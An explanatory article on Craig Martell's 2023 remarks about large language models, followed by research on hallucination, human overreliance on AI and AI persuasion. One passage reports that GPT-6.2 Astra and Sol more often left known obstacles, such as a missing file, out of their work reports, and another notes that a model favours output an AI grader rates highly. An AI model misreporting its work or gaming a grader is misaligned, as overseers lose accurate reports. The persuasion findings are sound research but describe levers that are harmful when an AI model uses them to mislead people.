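# Craig Martell's 2023 DEF CON talk on large language models and his "scared to death" remark

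## What Martell said in Baltimore and at DEF CON, and how it was reported

Craig Martell, an American computer scientist, was the US Defense Department's first chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, from 2022 to 2024. In 2023 he spoke publicly several times about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train LLMs on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables the programs to write and converse. Two of his appearances drew particular attention, one at a military technology conference in Baltimore in May and the other at the hacker convention DEF CON 31 in Las Vegas in August.

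Martell said "scared to death" in Baltimore on 3 May 2023, though people often attach the phrase to his DEF CON talk on 11 August. Global Government Forum's *Agencies ‘don’t have the tools’ to head off ChatGPT threat* (2023) gives the Baltimore date. The phrase does not appear in the reports of the DEF CON talk in VentureBeat, WeLiveSecurity (2023) and The Decoder's *Top Pentagon official warns against use of generative AI in military*. All three reports are summaries, so he may have repeated the phrase on stage without being quoted.

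Martell came to the Pentagon from industry and university teaching. His DEF CON speaker biography, printed with his *Shall we play a game?*, lists him as a former head of machine learning at Lyft, a former head of machine intelligence at Dropbox, and a leader of AI teams at LinkedIn. He was also a tenured professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, where his subject was natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language and includes LLMs. On 8 June 2022 he had been in the Pentagon job for three days, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Digital transformation, AI important in keeping battlefield edge, leaders say*.

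The abbreviation CDAO stands both for his title and for the office he ran, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. It combined four older groups: the Joint AI Center, the analytics team Advana, the chief data officer's staff and the Defense Digital Service. In March 2024, as the office prepared for new leadership, Martell told lawmakers that combining the groups and choosing priorities had antagonized some people, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the office was recently renamed the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

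### Baltimore, 3 May 2023

The Baltimore event was TechNet Cyber, a conference of the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association (AFCEA). Defense One's *The Pentagon’s AI Chief Is ‘Scared to Death’ of ChatGPT* reports that Martell spoke to a room full of software vendors, many of whom were selling AI products. Someone asked for his thoughts on generative AI. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon chief AI officer ‘scared to death’ of potential for AI* (2023) quotes his reply as "Yeah, I'm scared to death. That's my opinion."

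Martell didn't specify what scared him in that reply, but he described two worries in the rest of his remarks. He thought that people on his own side would rely on ChatGPT when it was wrong, and that adversaries would use it for disinformation, meaning false or misleading content spread to deceive. Both worries stem from ChatGPT's fluent, authoritative style, "so you believe it even when it's wrong", which Martell said makes it "a perfect tool for disinformation". His inference is reasonable, since readers who accept an unintended error because it sounds confident will probably accept a deliberate lie for the same reason.

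Breaking Defense quotes Martell describing his fear about using ChatGPT "as opposed to fears about our adversaries using it". He feared that people would trust it too much, while the companies behind it had neither built in the right safeguards nor given users a way to check its answers. He added that ChatGPT, when asked whether it can be trusted, in effect gives a very long no and leaves users to check its answers themselves.

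"Don't just sell us the generation," Martell told the vendors in the audience, according to Defense One. "Work on detection." Reports differ slightly on what he wanted detected. Defense One describes tools that would help readers tell AI-generated content from human writing, while Breaking Defense describes tools to make sure that what the models generate is accurate. A tool that correctly identifies a paragraph as machine-written doesn't show whether the paragraph is true. Martell's own words, about detecting "when that's happening" and warning people, fit either reading. He said "We are behind in that fight" and was clear that the Pentagon had no such tools.

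Defense One's reporter thought Martell was still open to military AI, even where the stakes were very high, provided that people did the work of training and monitoring the systems. Martell said every model is "already stale" by the time a customer gets it because its makers trained it on old data, so buyers need tools to monitor whether it still does what they paid for. At the same conference, Steve Wallace, chief technology officer of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), had brought up using AI to label data automatically. Martell said tools for that "just don't work" and that human experts had to do the labelling.

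The day before Martell spoke, DISA's director, Lt. Gen. Robert Skinner, opened a keynote address with an AI clone of his own voice and told the audience only afterwards. He called generative AI one of the most disruptive technologies in a very long time and predicted that those who learned both to use it and to protect against it would hold "the high ground". When reporters put Martell's remarks to him, Skinner said he was not scared. Breaking Defense quotes him as "not scared of generative AI" and Defense One as "I'm not scared generally about it", so one reporter may have misheard him. Both report that he called the technology a challenge for the department, and Defense One adds that he wanted it treated as a national issue.

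### The explanation on CNN, 7 August 2023

Martell explained the phrase three months later, in his first television interview since taking the job. CNN's *Amanpour* (2023) aired the interview on 7 August, the Monday before DEF CON, so he was explaining the Baltimore remark and could not have been responding to coverage of his DEF CON talk.

Christiane Amanpour, the presenter, reminded Martell that he had said he was scared to death by generative AI, and asked why. He told her he had really meant "the natural proclivity to believe things that speak authoritatively". His fear was more about people than about the AI. As a scientist he was delighted, and said that LLMs had moved the field forward by decades. But "from a product perspective, I don't believe we're ready," he said, because the models hallucinate, meaning that they present false statements as fact. He asked viewers to imagine asking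 a machine a highly technical question without knowing whether 30 or 40 percent of its answers were wrong. Those figures were illustrative and did not come from a test.

He also gave a rough rule for deciding when an LLM is good enough. He said the models were already close to good enough for generating ideas, since a person can check an idea afterwards. But if a soldier asks how to use equipment that has just arrived on the battlefield, the answer must be correct 99.999 percent of the time.

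Disinformation came up only when Amanpour raised it as a separate topic. She pointed out that users could easily remove the watermarks that AI companies had promised to put on generated content, and asked whether that worried him. "A great deal," he said, adding that the Pentagon would want a watermark that nobody could remove. But he did not mention disinformation when he explained what had scared him, which makes his account a bit simpler than his remarks in May, when the sentence that began with his "biggest fear" ended with disinformation. The CNN version still seems fair to him on the whole, because misplaced trust was prominent in the Baltimore remarks and the disinformation argument depended on it.

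### The DEF CON session, 11 August 2023

Martell's 45-minute session was scheduled for 3 p.m. on the Friday. Its title began with "Shall we play a game?", a line spoken by the military computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*. In the rest of the title, Martell made his point that an LLM may talk like a human without being able to reason like one.

Martell wrote in his abstract that a simulation in 1979 fooled NORAD, the North American air defence command, into believing that a full-scale Soviet nuclear attack was under way, which made the plot of *WarGames* look more plausible. Forty years after the film, he wrote, LLMs were becoming a synonym for AI as a whole, which he called "a dangerous detour in AI's development". He promised an off-the-cuff discussion of how the Pentagon was balancing speed with accountability, and of what hackers could contribute.

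What he delivered was closer to a class. Martell also taught machine learning at Northeastern University, and VentureBeat describes him treating the session as a lecture and repeatedly asking the audience for opinions and answers. WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, published the account of someone who was there. Put together, the two reports give this sequence:

- An LLM predicts the next word from the words before it, much as Amazon predicts the next purchase.
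- Prediction is easier in translation, where perhaps five words would fit, and in computer code, which has a strict format.
- Fluent output is no evidence of reasoning, but humans "evolved to treat things that speak fluently as reasoning beings".
- The pursuit of fluency produces hallucinations.
- Finding the errors is hard work, above all for the non-experts who have most reason to ask.
- How many errors are tolerable depends on the use.

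Martell used himself to illustrate hallucination. When he asked ChatGPT who Craig Martell was, it answered that he was the character Stephen Baldwin played in *The Usual Suspects*. A quick search exposes that error, but thirty paragraphs of plausible text on an unfamiliar subject are harder to check. VentureBeat reports that he asked how long it would take to sort the true statements in such a text from the false. WeLiveSecurity's examples of tolerable error are 20 percent for a translation from English into German and possibly zero for a life-and-death decision on the battlefield. VentureBeat reports a standard of "five nines", the same 99.999 percent he had given on CNN.

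The accounts differ on who or what should check a model's output. WeLiveSecurity's writer understood Martell to mean that a human has to be involved, and that one model should not validate another. The Decoder reports that he wanted reliable mechanisms to validate output automatically before anyone uses it. He could have wanted humans to check the models of 2023 until automatic checks were built, but neither outlet reports this.

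Martell ended with an appeal to the audience. "I need hackers everywhere to tell us how this stuff breaks," he said. Without knowing how the models break, he explained, the Pentagon could not set its acceptability conditions, his term for the measured level of correctness that a given use requires. Without those conditions, it could not push industry to build the right thing and so would have nothing it could deploy. WeLiveSecurity quoted a rougher version, in which he told the audience to "go hack the hell out of those things". He was asking for red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose, with permission, to find its flaws. Michigan Public (2023) explained that a contest elsewhere at the convention was opening the red teaming that AI companies did internally to a much broader group.

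### How the two occasions ran together

The themes of the three appearances overlap enough to confuse, but they are not the same:

| Theme | Baltimore, 3 May | CNN, 7 August | DEF CON, 11 August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Scared to death" | He said it | Amanpour quoted it and he explained it | Not in the abstract or the three reports |
| People trust fluent text too much | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disinformation | Central | Only in reply to a question about watermarks | Not in the abstract or the three reports |
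| LLMs do not reason | He said they lack a human grasp of context | Not discussed | Central |
| Required accuracy depends on the use | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| Whom he asked for help | Software vendors | Nobody in particular | Hackers |

According to the reports, disinformation was a theme of Martell's Baltimore remarks and his CNN interview, and he used the phrase "perfect tool for disinformation" only in Baltimore. The DEF CON reports don't mention him saying he was scared to death, which is decent evidence, though not proof, that he didn't say it there. Such a remark from a senior official would have been an obvious thing to quote, and The Decoder's writer may well have worked from a recording, since the article's picture is credited to DEFCONConference, the convention's video channel. OODA Loop (2023) isn't independent evidence, since its text is mostly a reprint of VentureBeat's.

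The outlets emphasized different parts of the talk. VentureBeat opened with the claim that LLMs are not sentient and cannot reason, and quoted the appeal to hackers soon after. WeLiveSecurity opened with the appeal, which its writer found unusual for a government official. The Decoder strayed furthest from the talk's content by reporting in its headline that Martell warned against the military use of generative AI. The article itself is milder. In it, he names coding as a useful application, mentions that his team is starting to look for others, and objects to using LLMs without effective validation. A fairer summary would have been that the military should not use generative AI yet, and not without checks.

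By November the two occasions had appeared together in print. An Associated Press interview carried by Newsday begins by saying that Martell is alarmed by the potential of systems like ChatGPT "to deceive and sow disinformation". The next sentence calls his DEF CON talk on the technology a huge hit. Both statements are accurate, but a reader could reasonably conclude that the talk was about disinformation.

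The mix-up changes what Martell seems to have feared. Next to the *WarGames* abstract, "scared to death" makes him sound as if he expected a computer to start a war. On CNN he had rejected that sort of talk, calling AI neither a panacea nor a Pandora's box and complaining of "fearmongering" as well as hype. If the disinformation line is moved into the DEF CON talk, the danger becomes a foreign propagandist, and his appeal to hackers is hard to understand. Someone who wants ChatGPT to produce falsehoods would hardly be stopped by a list of the ways it gets things wrong. Such a list would be a good deal of help to a soldier who needs to know whether to connect widget A to widget B, the example Martell gave in Las Vegas.

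## Whether fluent models reason, and why they state falsehoods

Martell's appeal to hackers in Las Vegas came with an explanation of why LLMs go wrong. The reports of the talk give it in pieces, but it runs roughly like this:

1. An LLM predicts the next word from the words before it.
2. Its developers train it for fluency and not for logic.
3. So nothing in the process makes it keep to the truth or draw valid conclusions.
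4. So it will sometimes hallucinate.

VentureBeat quotes Martell as saying, "You can predict a whole sequence of next words based upon a massive context," and reports that he tied hallucination to the lack of reasoning. In an interview carried by SecurityWeek, he put step 3 more bluntly, calling commercial LLMs "definitely not constrained to tell the truth". ChatGPT's answer that he was a character in *The Usual Suspects* fits the pattern, since it has the form of a correct reply and includes a real actor and a real film.

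Martell's conclusion has held up better than his argument. LLMs still hallucinate, but they have also proved famous theorems, and the best available explanation of hallucination doesn't depend on next-word prediction or a lack of reasoning.

### Next-word prediction, with an example

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". An LLM computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) it could write next. Say it gives Canberra 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and everything else a combined 0.1. (These numbers are invented, and a current model would do much better.) The program then usually samples the next token, drawing it at random in proportion to the probabilities. About three times in ten, it will write that the capital of Australia is Sydney, in a grammatical sentence that reads as confidently as the true one. The program adds the word to the text and repeats the process,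 so whatever it writes next will tend to fit Sydney.

Developers can instead make the program always choose the most likely word. That would fix this example, because Canberra is the most likely, but it would cause more errors wherever a false answer is the most likely.

Step 2 is too strong a description of this stage, which developers call pretraining. Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. When the training text has Canberra, the model above incurs a penalty of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Raising Canberra's probability to 0.9 would cut the penalty to about 0.11. Pretraining pushes the model towards the truth here, but only because most text about Australia's capital gets it right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that LLMs seldom err on facts that come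 up often, such as Einstein's birthday.

### What "trained to predict words" leaves open

Next-word prediction is the task that developers set. It doesn't settle what a network computes in order to do the task well.

Kalai and colleagues, for a different purpose, compare the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the two before it. Those are "out of" in both sentences, so it has no way to choose between "her" and "his" and must be wrong at least half the time. A modern LLM also predicts the next word, but it takes in the whole sentence and can use the pronoun at the start to keep track of who lost it. Similarly, the surest way to predict what follows "417 × 38 =" is to multiply. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given network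 has learned to do that or has picked up a cruder method.

Kalai and colleagues go further, writing that from a purely statistical viewpoint, the view of an LLM as autocomplete matters no more than the fact that people also produce one word at a time.

Martell's account also leaves out a kind of training that became prominent only after his talk. Developers make a reasoning model by further training an LLM on problems with checkable answers, such as math questions with known results or programming tasks with automatic tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, working through intermediate steps. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of steps that led to correct answers and less likely to produce others.

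The finished model still writes one token at a time, so step 1 remains true of it. Step 3 no longer holds, at least in subjects where a program can mark the answer, because a wrong solution gets no reward, however elegant it is. However, a program that checks only the final answer will also reward a lucky guess or a shortcut.

The extra steps can help with a task as simple as counting letters. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave 2 or 3 in ten trials. The company's reasoning model, R1, spells the word out letter by letter and reliably gets 1. Part of the difficulty is that the models receive the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter.

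### The proofs of 2026

Two AI-written proofs from November 2026 are much stronger evidence of reasoning than counting letters. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a proof that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, followed with another. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described both that month in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem is an algebraic relative of the better-known P versus NP question and had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers. The proofs establish that no method can compute it with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table.

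The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, was proved with AI in the same month. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a 21 November commentary on OpenAI's newest models, mentions only "a claimed Lean proof" by way of Claude, which Mowshowitz had not yet covered. Both VP ≠ VNP proofs also have Lean versions.

Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from what came before. Martell worried that people take fluent text for reasoned text, but Lean rejects a proof with a gap, however fluent the writing. The models also could not have copied these proofs from their training text, because nobody had found any before.

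There are far too many possible proofs for an AI to find one by blind guessing, so it must somehow be picking out promising steps, which is most of what people mean by mathematical reasoning. A sceptic could object that the rigour is in Lean and that the AI merely produces attempts until one passes. That is partly right, but mathematicians also throw away most of their attempts.

Benchmark scores support the same conclusion, though they are weaker evidence because developers can optimize for them. OpenAI's launch page for an earlier model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It also lists 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out by playing.

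If reasoning means getting from premises to a conclusion by valid steps, the claim that LLMs can't reason at all is now wrong.

### Martell's later view, and reasoning "like" a human

The title of the DEF CON talk made the weaker claim that speaking like a human "doesn't mean it can reason like one". That is still right as a warning about what one can infer from fluent speech. ChatGPT's fluency in 2023 was no evidence that it could prove anything, and today's evidence that models can do so comes from their proofs.

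Martell's view doesn't seem to have changed much. In March 2024, shortly before he left the Pentagon, he told a House subcommittee that he was frustrated with companies pitching AI "magic". He said sellers presented AI as a single technology that wins or loses wars, a view he called "fundamentally flawed". His complaint was more about how AI is sold than about whether it reasons. The Washington Times reported that he was still optimistic about AI's potential and wanted people to judge each use separately.

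Martell returned to the question of whether models reason after the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin hired him as chief technology officer, an appointment reported in Washington Technology's *Lockheed hires former Pentagon AI lead as tech chief* (2025). At an aerospace conference in Orlando, he defined AI as simply statistics at scale, according to Aerospace America's *In the Race Against China, U.S. AI Leadership Depends on High-Quality Data*. He explained that you gather data from the past and build a model to predict the future, and said, "There is no thinking, there is no cognition, there is no magic."

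"Statistics at scale" fairly describes how developers build an LLM. As an argument that the LLM cannot think, it has the same gap as step 1, because it goes straight from how the network was built to a claim about what it does. The argument is also a bit dated, since a reasoning model learns partly from its own graded attempts, which are data from the past only in a stretched sense. If Martell means conscious understanding by "cognition", no theorem will settle whether the models have it, and nobody can infer from his claim what they will be unable to do.

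The models' uneven abilities are better evidence that they don't reason the way people do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. A person who could solve such problems would rarely have this much trouble understanding a request. This is one commentator's judgement, based partly on other users' feedback, and not a measurement. He adds that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which is roughly what one would expect from training against automatic marking.

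### Why models guess

Reasoning ability doesn't help much with a question like "What is this stranger's birthday?" because the answer depends on whether the date was in the training text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. When they asked three popular chatbots for the title of his dissertation, none got the title or the year right.

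Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. The part about pretraining compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors picked at random, and use the model as the judge. It passes a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

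error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. (A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match how often things turn out true, like a weather forecaster who is right about rain 70 percent of the time when forecasting 70 percent.) Take the birthday of someone who never appears in the training text. The judge can do no better than a coin toss, so its error rate is about 1/2. There are 364 wrong dates for the right one, which makes |V|/|E| tiny, and ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. The bound then comes out close to 1. That agrees with common sense, since a blind guess at a birthday is nearly always wrong.

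For rare facts in general, they use Alan Turing's idea that the share of things appearing exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a model that has only been pretrained should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. In 2023, facts about Martell were probably more like these rare facts than like facts about Einstein.

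The result holds even if the training text contains no errors. It doesn't depend on next-word prediction, and it also applies to reasoning models and models that search for documents. So Martell was right to expect hallucinations from the way developers build LLMs, but wrong about the cause. A model that hallucinates a birthday can still reason well.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucinations are unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of them on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues offer a trivial counterexample, a program with a calculator and a list of known answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else. The dispute is partly about definitions, since Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, which presumably includes "I don't know". For someone in Martell's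 old job, the counterexample is the more useful result, because an honest refusal does far less harm than a confident mistake.

The second part of the explanation is why developers haven't trained models to stop guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The model in the earlier example, which gives Canberra a probability of 0.6, has an expected score of 0.6 if it answers Canberra and 0 if it declines. Even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined are scored this way. The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score below a decent answer that contains hallucinations.

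They propose stating in the question how sure the model must be to answer, and marking accordingly. With a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If the model is 60 percent sure of "Canberra", giving that answer has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, so it is better to decline.

Human raters make the problem of false statements worse. Developers often train models on people's preferences between answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how raters tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can score higher than an honest refusal. Step 2 of Martell's argument is closest to the truth on this point.

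The benchmark explanation is convincing but incomplete. Three of the four people who wrote the paper worked at OpenAI, and it suits a developer to blame public leaderboards, which don't decide what a company rewards in its own training. Post-training has still reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. GPT-4 was also well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, which suggests that a model already has much of the information it needs to decline to answer.

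### How often models hallucinate

Hallucination rates vary enormously with the test, and some headline numbers are easy to misread. AIgazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 Shows 50% Knowledge Accuracy but 89% Hallucination Rate* takes its 89 percent from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Of the questions the model failed to get right, it gave a wrong answer to 89 percent and declined the rest, so the figure isn't the share of all its answers that were false. If the 50 percent accuracy comes from the same questions, GPT-5.4 was right on about 50 in every 100, wrong on about 44 or 45, and declined only 5 or 6. One would expect this pattern if right-or-wrong marking had taught the model to guess.

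GPT-5.4 is older than GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, so its score can't be used to estimate theirs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company tested the model for hallucination on cases that users had flagged. This is useful for comparing one model with the next, but it would overstate the error rate in ordinary use because users flag the answers that went wrong.

OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, have shown a different problem. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports the increase in two tests and gives a missing file as an example of an obstacle. In that example, the model runs into the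 missing file and doesn't mention it. It isn't filling a gap in its knowledge, so the omission isn't a hallucination in Kalai and colleagues' sense, and rewarding "I don't know" wouldn't obviously prevent it. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

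## Why people believe fluent answers, and the fear of disinformation

Hallucinations are harmful mainly when readers miss them, which Martell blamed on people's evolved habit of taking fluent speakers for reasoning beings. "We as humans, I believe, are duped by fluency," he told the DEF CON audience, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder reports that he therefore warned against treating chatbots as human.

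Claims about evolution are hard to test, but researchers have found that people generally accept wrong answers from LLMs too readily, although the amount of plausible detail seems to matter more than smooth wording. It is less clear whether the fear of disinformation is justified. LLMs are very persuasive in experiments, but there is little evidence so far that they have changed an election.

### The cost of checking

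The 30 paragraphs in Martell's example would be hard for a non-expert to check, even if errors were rare. Martell gave no error rate, but if each paragraph independently had a 1 percent chance of containing a false statement, the chance of at least one falsehood in the 30 would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. If the chance per paragraph were 5 percent, it would be about 79 percent.

A reader who knows these odds still doesn't know which paragraph to check. At 5 percent, the reader should expect one or two bad paragraphs. If checking each paragraph properly takes ten minutes, finding them takes five hours. An expert could skim most of the text, but someone who needed to ask the question can't. To bring the risk of any bad paragraph in the text down to 1 percent, each paragraph would need a 99.97 percent chance of being right, which makes Martell's demand for five nines seem less excessive.

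An LLM tends to build on its mistakes, so its errors cluster instead of occurring independently. For a given average error rate, this clustering makes error-free texts more likely and raises the average number of errors in the texts that have any.

### Experiments on overreliance

Overreliance means accepting a model's output more often than its accuracy warrants. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell an LLM's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its explanations. Each of their 301 participants saw 40 exam or trivia questions with an LLM's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

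The researchers then calculated how often a participant gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. Participants who read the LLMs' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. So the models contained information about their reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

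Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study is fairly close to a direct test of Martell's claim, but it varied the length of explanations rather than their fluency, and no participant saw a clumsy one. People were less confident in answers that began "I am not sure", and matching such phrases to the model's internal probability brought people's confidence closer to the model's actual accuracy.

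It didn't improve the participants' own answers, probably because most of them knew too little about the subjects. When they overruled the LLM on exam questions, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the LLM had been right on 39 percent of those questions.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust an unreliable model by using it. In the third of its four experiments, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, and then received AI advice on five of them, either in a conversation with an LLM or as a one-line hint. The advice on the first four of these questions was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it always contradicted a correct answer that students were, on average, 95 percent sure of.

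The table gives the share of students in the conversation groups who abandoned that correct answer:

| | The LLM had been right four times | The LLM had been wrong four times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students learned the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the LLM's record made no reliable difference (the gap between 38 and 48 percent could be due to chance). With feedback, students whose LLM had already been wrong were less likely to accept its error, but two-thirds of those whose LLM had a perfect record accepted it. This is a problem for anyone deploying a model that is nearly always right, because its good record makes its rare mistakes more convincing.

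Conversations changed 42 percent of answers, while one-line hints changed only 17 percent, so the students weren't simply deferring to a machine. But the LLM was instructed to persuade them and allowed to lie, so these figures probably exaggerate how often people would accept an LLM's unintentional errors.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who answered questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions and the model so that the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people who could consult it.

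In a later experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 percent, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. When participants had ten cents at stake on each answer, those with AI got 17 percent right, compared with 33 percent for those without it. Access to an LLM seems to encourage people to guess, as scoring rules encourage LLMs to do.

An experiment in which the advice is almost always wrong can't show whether AI does harm on balance. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using a chatbot that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. PsyPost reports that people working alone solved about 46 percent of the reasoning problems. With the chatbot, they solved 71 percent when it was right and roughly 31 percent when it was wrong. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially*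 (2026), people rejected wrong advice far more often when they had both a reward for accuracy and immediate feedback.

On those figures, the chatbot improves average accuracy as long as it is right more than about 38 percent of the time. Current models should easily exceed that on such problems, so relying on them is often sensible. But Martell was mainly concerned with uses in which a single error can kill, and higher average accuracy doesn't make those uses safe.

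People also reject good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75 percent of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5 percent of trials, and the AI was right in about two-thirds of those cases. They rejected about 28 percent of the correct advice and 39 percent of the wrong advice. Changing how the interface presented the advice affected how often people followed it, but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. So Martell's fear in Baltimore that "we trust it too much" is only part of the problem. People are bad at knowing when to trust an AI, and making them more suspicious in general would also lead them to reject more correct advice.

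### Persuasion on purpose

Martell's other worry in Baltimore was deliberate deception by adversaries. Its targets may not be able to tell it from honest error. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students used an LLM assistant that the researchers had told to mislead them. Those who had learned that the assistant was usually wrong rated accidental error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale.

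In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how well LLMs persuade people on political issues. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 LLMs instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

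What the developers and users told the models to do mattered more than many people had feared size or personal data would:

- Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.
- Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than 1 point.
- Ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
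- A system that picked the most persuasive of several candidate replies raised a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9. That put it at least level with one version of the much larger GPT-4o.

The last result is the most useful to a propagandist because anyone can download a small open model and run it without the safeguards of a commercial chatbot.

Making the models more persuasive made them somewhat less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate overall. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

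The models persuaded people by making many claims, and the changes that increased the number of claims also tended to make more of them false. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It wrote almost instantly and averaged 294 words per reply, against the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since received extra coaching.

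These results support Martell's remark that "you believe it even when it's wrong", but they suggest a cause other than the authoritative manner he blamed. The number of checkable claims explained much of the AI's advantage over the human persuaders. Differences in emphatic and hedging words didn't explain it. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans, though it also hedged less. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied.

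When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

### Influence operations and elections

The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says that the 2024 US presidential election "was supposed to be" the first AI election. The operations that OpenAI exposed that year were unimpressive. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel* reports on five, which by OpenAI's account reached few people. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes another, in which Iranian accounts wrote about the US and UK elections for five websites and about a dozen fake personas on X.

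OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public in 2024 that AI helped such groups write more and translate better, but did not help with their main problem, which was getting the material in front of people in a way that seemed credible.

The operations continued. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian group that returned after an earlier exposure, this time targeting Africa and the UK. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers accounts that invented personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticized the US. They also used ChatGPT to write code for automating logins. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reports a ban on accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel.

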